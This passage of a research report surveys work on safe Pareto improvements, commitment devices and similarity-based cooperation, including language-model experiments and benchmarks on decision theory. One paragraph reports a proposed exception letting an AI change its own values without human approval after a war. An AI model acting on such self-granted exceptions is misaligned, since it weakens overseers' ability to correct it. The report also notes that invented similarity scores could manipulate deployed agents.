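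The two sides might also insist on different substitutes for war, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose programs that bargain as before but "renegotiate" if they clash. Each program proposes outcomes that are better for both sides, and the programs carry one out if their proposals match. Under certain conditions, each side prefers to use such a program, and neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the desert game, each country would get at least 2.

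Those conditions are demanding. The two sides must commit independently, each must be able to check what the other's program would have done in different circumstances, and neither can expect that parties who refuse to participate will bargain harder against those who do. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the argument may not need independent commitments, but CLR has not yet checked this precisely.

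Oesterheld has also pointed out that, although an SPI is better for everyone than the default instructions, a country might do even better with a third option, such as telling its delegate always to demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve this problem by starting from any programs the parties might choose, with no special default.

A country also can't easily verify that the other's delegate treats a cost of 1 as if it were 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments whose breach would be visible from the play of the game. In one version, the players first commit to a real action for every combination of symbolic moves, then write down their symbolic moves and reveal them at the same time. Neither player has to inspect the other's values or code.

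This method is easier to verify but works in fewer games. The players keep their own preferences, so the new payoffs must preserve the structure of the old ones, meaning that each player's new payoff is the old one multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper, every payoff is halved and increased by 2.5, so the payoff from a clash rises from −9 to −2 while a payoff of 5 stays the same.

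No such change can improve the desert game. When one country gets 8 and the other 2, neither can gain without the other losing, so both numbers must stay the same. If a formula of this kind leaves two numbers unchanged, it leaves every number unchanged, including −10. Payments between the countries wouldn't help, because the total of 10 is already the maximum. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the symbolic outcome, SPIs exist in almost every game in which the players' total payoff varies.

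Timing may matter as much as verification. DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal can lose from threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. It would lack that reason if it set its demands before adopting the goal, expecting its successor to absorb the threats.

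Well-meant rules could also prevent safe Pareto improvements. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war that left no one to give that approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that situation and considers the added risk of misalignment minimal, though the agenda does not test that judgement.

CLR expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without its help. It works on them because hasty early commitments might rule them out and the stakes are large. Its agenda, published in April 2026, proposes testing whether current language models endorse such commitments, further studying when agents would accept SPIs, and preparing for AI systems to do some of that research. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. CLR estimates that the equivalent of only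 about two and a half people work full-time on SPIs.

### Commitment devices for language models

Experiments with language models offer some evidence on whether AI agents can use commitment devices at all. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of mechanism for supporting cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
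- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see how their new partners have behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them, under a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions.

Tewolde and colleagues tested these in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma (the game in FOCAL's agenda about undercutting on quality), a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model was told to maximize its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

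In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partners' records) | 0.32 | not measured |
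| Reputation (also their past partners' records) | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. When a mechanism was available, the models most often justified their decisions by their own payoffs and by equilibrium reasoning, so their cooperation did not depend on good will. Competition reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism, but raised it almost to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues prove that both players can reach the cooperative payoffs in equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so theory alone would not have predicted these differences.

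The results show that language models can use commitment devices to make promises enforceable. They are much weaker evidence about premature demands, because each of these games has an obvious cooperative outcome. The experiment also had the models choose among rival mediators or contracts by voting on one another's proposals, with ties broken at random, but two countries disputing a desert would first have to agree to such a vote.

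## Cooperation between similar agents, in decision theory and in language models

Two agents may have reason to cooperate just because each knows that the other makes decisions in much the same way, even if they have no contract, will never meet again and cannot run each other's code. Researchers call this similarity-based cooperation.

In the keep-or-give game, keeping guarantees the agent 1, and a gift from the other player is worth 3. EDT therefore recommends giving if doing so raises the probability of receiving a gift by more than 1/3. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent 60% of the time, giving raises that probability from 40% to 60%, which is not enough. If they make the same choice 70% of the time, giving raises it from 30% to 70%, so EDT recommends giving.

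Two copies of one language model have the same probability of giving, but they may choose differently because models normally pick their words partly at random. An agent that knew it gave exactly half the time would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, so EDT would recommend keeping. An agent that thought every probability of giving from 0 to 1 was equally likely for itself would put its copy's chance of giving at 2/3 if it gave and 1/3 if it kept. That difference of exactly 1/3 would leave it indifferent between giving and keeping.

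Oesterheld and several co-authors applied the idea to learned policies in the 2023 conference paper *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Each player submits a policy, which chooses an action after receiving a number that measures how much the two policies differ. A policy might cooperate only when the number is low. Switching to a less cooperative policy raises the number and can lead the other policy to defect, so even players who follow CDT can have a reason to cooperate. The paper assumes that a trustworthy measure of difference exists.

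### Newcomb's problem and the chance of being a simulation

Without such a signal, CDT recommends keeping no matter how similar the players are. In their paper on CDT, Cooper and colleagues examine whether different beliefs about the agent's own position could change that. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

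EDT recommends taking one box, since agents who do so can expect to find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the boxes and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Taking one box is the ex ante optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff judged before the problem begins.

But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, in which case the agent can't be sure it is real. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real agent's box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, one-boxing is better by an expected $499,500 on purely causal grounds.

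Cooper and colleagues then consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. One-boxing is still the better policy, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing. They model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. There is therefore one agent on heads and two on tails. Under a rule called Generalised Thirding, the agent divides its credence in proportion to the expected number of agents in each position, so it gives credence 1/3 to being the simulation. One-boxing is then better by about $332,667.

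Philosophers dispute this rule. The rival view, Halfing, leaves the probability of tails at 1/2 and so gives only 1/4 to being the simulation. CDT still recommends one-boxing here, but the choice of rule can change its recommendation in other cases. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would still be the better policy, earning $750,000 on average against $650,000 for taking both boxes. CDT would favour one-boxing by about $67,000 under Thirding, but it would favour taking both boxes by $50,000 under Halfing.

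### What CDT can accept

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that CDT with Generalised Thirding accepts the ex ante optimal policy when all the parties are exact copies. Accepting a policy means that an agent that expects to follow it sees no better act. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to parties that resemble the agent more loosely. They use a dependence function, which gives the other party's probability of each action for any policy the agent might follow. If this function is differentiable, with no jumps or sharp corners, there are self-locating beliefs under which CDT accepts every ex ante optimal policy.

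In effect, the agent weights the possibility of being each party by how strongly that party responds to the agent's policy. The causal benefit of an act is proportional to what the agent would gain, ex ante, by shifting its policy slightly towards that act. No slight shift can improve on the best policy, so no other act looks better to an agent following that policy.

Cooper and colleagues' example of twin bank robbers shows that policies that are far from best can pass the same test. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only she cooperates and 2 if both defect. Her twin Theodora wakes twice and makes a decision each time. She has no memory of the first awakening during the second, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability F(*p*) = 1/6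 + 2*p*² − 4*p*³/3. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)².

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | Does CDT accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 (the worst policy) | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 (the best policy) | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times on each of two awakenings and followed the majority with probability 5/6. With six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being a simulation. If she expects to defect for certain, one cooperating simulation can't change the majority. Cooperating would then achieve nothing in a simulation and lower her payoff by 2 in reality, so CDT permits full defection. If she expects to cooperate with probability 0.36, the possible gain and loss from cooperating balance exactly, so CDT also permits this policy, which is the worst available.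 The theorem therefore shows that CDT permits the best policy, but it doesn't give a CDT agent a way to choose that policy over the others CDT permits.

If the dependence function has jumps, CDT may not even permit the best policy. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining 0 and poison −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy can be sure the wine is safe, so CDT recommends drinking it. Believing that it might be the predictor's simulation doesn't help, because even if drinking in the simulation gets the wine poisoned, the real agent won't drink it. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs solve this case. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, and none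 to being in a situation that cannot arise.

A more basic objection is that a prediction need not involve a conscious copy. A predictor might instead study the agent's genes, and Theodora is another person, not a copy. Cooper and colleagues reply that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves. If a prediction is certain to match what the agent does, the agent might treat it as a copy.

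That is a lot to accept, because an agent may have to give credence to being someone who sees different things than it does. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT could otherwise fail to support cooperation between twins who wear different-coloured shoes, since each could tell which twin she was. The objection is much weaker for the programs in Cooper's work on program equilibrium, which actually run one another and can't tell from their inputs whether they are in a simulation.

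### How well language models know the theories

Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez created the dataset now called DTBench to test what language models know about Newcomb-like problems and which decision theory they favour. Oesterheld wrote most of its multiple-choice questions. The 407 capability questions have correct answers. For example, a model might have to work out what CDT would recommend in a particular scenario. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing scores 40%.

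Another 130 questions are about attitudes and have no agreed answer. One cites a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. Given this information, the model has to answer whether it agrees more with EDT or CDT.

The dataset's creators found that more capable models tended to give more EDT-leaning answers, even after allowing for how well each model understood the scenario. The cause is unclear, but this result counts against one possible explanation, that all models lean towards EDT and the capable ones are just better at working out which answer fits it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

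A model can give EDT-leaning answers without accepting EDT, because EDT agrees with functional decision theory (FDT) on most of these questions. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In an online comment, Cooper reviewed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain the disagreements on those 13.

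Cooper left out another 16 responses because their questions also test something else. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a user's program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends, and the model has to decide whether the assistant must warn the user. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer but may only reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

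DTBench's capability questions are now nearly too easy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. Cooper published this work from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The index combines the capability questions (20%) with a test of whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent (20%) and a test of how well it judges philosophical and strategic arguments (60%). On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

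Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the largest component, so the index depends heavily on agreement with one researcher's judgement. Other researchers also rated some of the arguments, and they agreed with one another much more closely than models agreed with them.

### Telling models how similar they are

A model can know what EDT recommends without acting on it. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, sampling each decision ten times. When they did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in CoopEval.

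Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.
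- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven samples out of ten, but returned to always defecting at higher levels.

Ten samples are too few to measure a rate like Claude's precisely, but a change from never cooperating to always cooperating is hard to attribute to chance.

Kundu and colleagues propose a rule that captures much of this behaviour. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with a probability equal to the similarity score, and will otherwise carry on as before. Under this rule, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma once similarity exceeds 50%. In the keep-or-give game, the threshold would be 1/3. Some models instead treated the score as the probability that both players would choose alike. Taken literally, this reading would raise the keep-or-give threshold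 to 2/3, so the same score can justify different choices depending on how a model interprets it.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. Another language model checked this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification and found that the player's own payoff mattered throughout, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the models relied more on the argument that players who reason alike will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as CDT recommends and treated the other player's choice as separate from its own even at 100% similarity.

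Much of the cooperation depended little on real evidence about the other player. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a further test with five models, Kundu and colleagues named the source of the score. Whether the source was a set of moral dilemmas, a personality test or a science exam made little difference. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random dice rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely dismissed these random scores as noise, and they too sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%.

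Claude's behaviour also changed once the researchers named a source. Its cooperation now rose steadily with similarity and was generally high from 60% upwards. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores from the five models' answers to existing tests, and compared them with the estimates the models made after reading one another's answers and reasoning. The table shows the average payoffs when the models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

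| Basis of the similarity score | Calculated from answers | Estimated by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality test | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Difficult academic exam | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The best of these results are slightly above the 0.70 for mediation in CoopEval, although that experiment used somewhat different models. But a high similarity score can mislead. GPT-5.4 mini also received high scores on most of the tests, and a model that cooperated with it for that reason would lose out. The estimates can also differ greatly from the calculated scores. On the exam, the models often gave different answers but judged one another highly similar after reading the reasoning. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with invented scores.

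Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a public goods game with more than two players. The proposed rule sets the same 50% threshold for this game as for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the models cooperated less than the rule predicts.

### Training against copies

Training may also change how models treat their copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note on which Cooper gave input, describes an experiment with Kimi K2.6. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes it more likely to repeat responses that score well. Kimi faced situations such as deciding whether to cut prices at a market stall when another instance of Kimi ran the rival stall. Each instance got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

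Kimi responded to each prompt 16 times, and each response received its average payoff against the other 15. Training reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose 12 responses cooperate and 4 defect. Each defector averages 1.6 and each cooperator about 0.47. With these payoffs, defectors score 17/15, or about 1.13, more than cooperators in any mixed group of 16. (In a very large group the gap would approach exactly 1.)

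If every response in a group cooperates, each scores 1, and if every response defects, each scores 0. The scores within either group are equal, so training has nothing to reinforce. Training rewards only the advantage a response gains by defecting while the others stay the same, which is the comparison causal decision theory (CDT) makes.

A model can learn to defect here without having adopted CDT. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2, so EDT recommends cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that the copy cooperates by more than 1/2. For an agent with no idea how likely it is to cooperate, the increase would be only 1/3, so EDT would also recommend defecting.

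The better evidence comes from Kimi's answers to abstract questions. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. On the question about the LessWrong survey, the share of CDT answers in repeated samples rose from 11.8% to 25.4%.

These views were not very stable. Before training, Kimi never called it irrational to cooperate with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but after training it did so 18 times out of 20. Yet when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, the trained model still answered no all 20 times. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it back to the view that cooperation is rational.

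The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with little compute, and think it very unlikely that companies would train models on such direct imitations of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents might involve far more practice, but its pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and less consistent. Developers might also easily override that pressure by training for the attitudes they want. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* does not estimate how large the effect would be in production.
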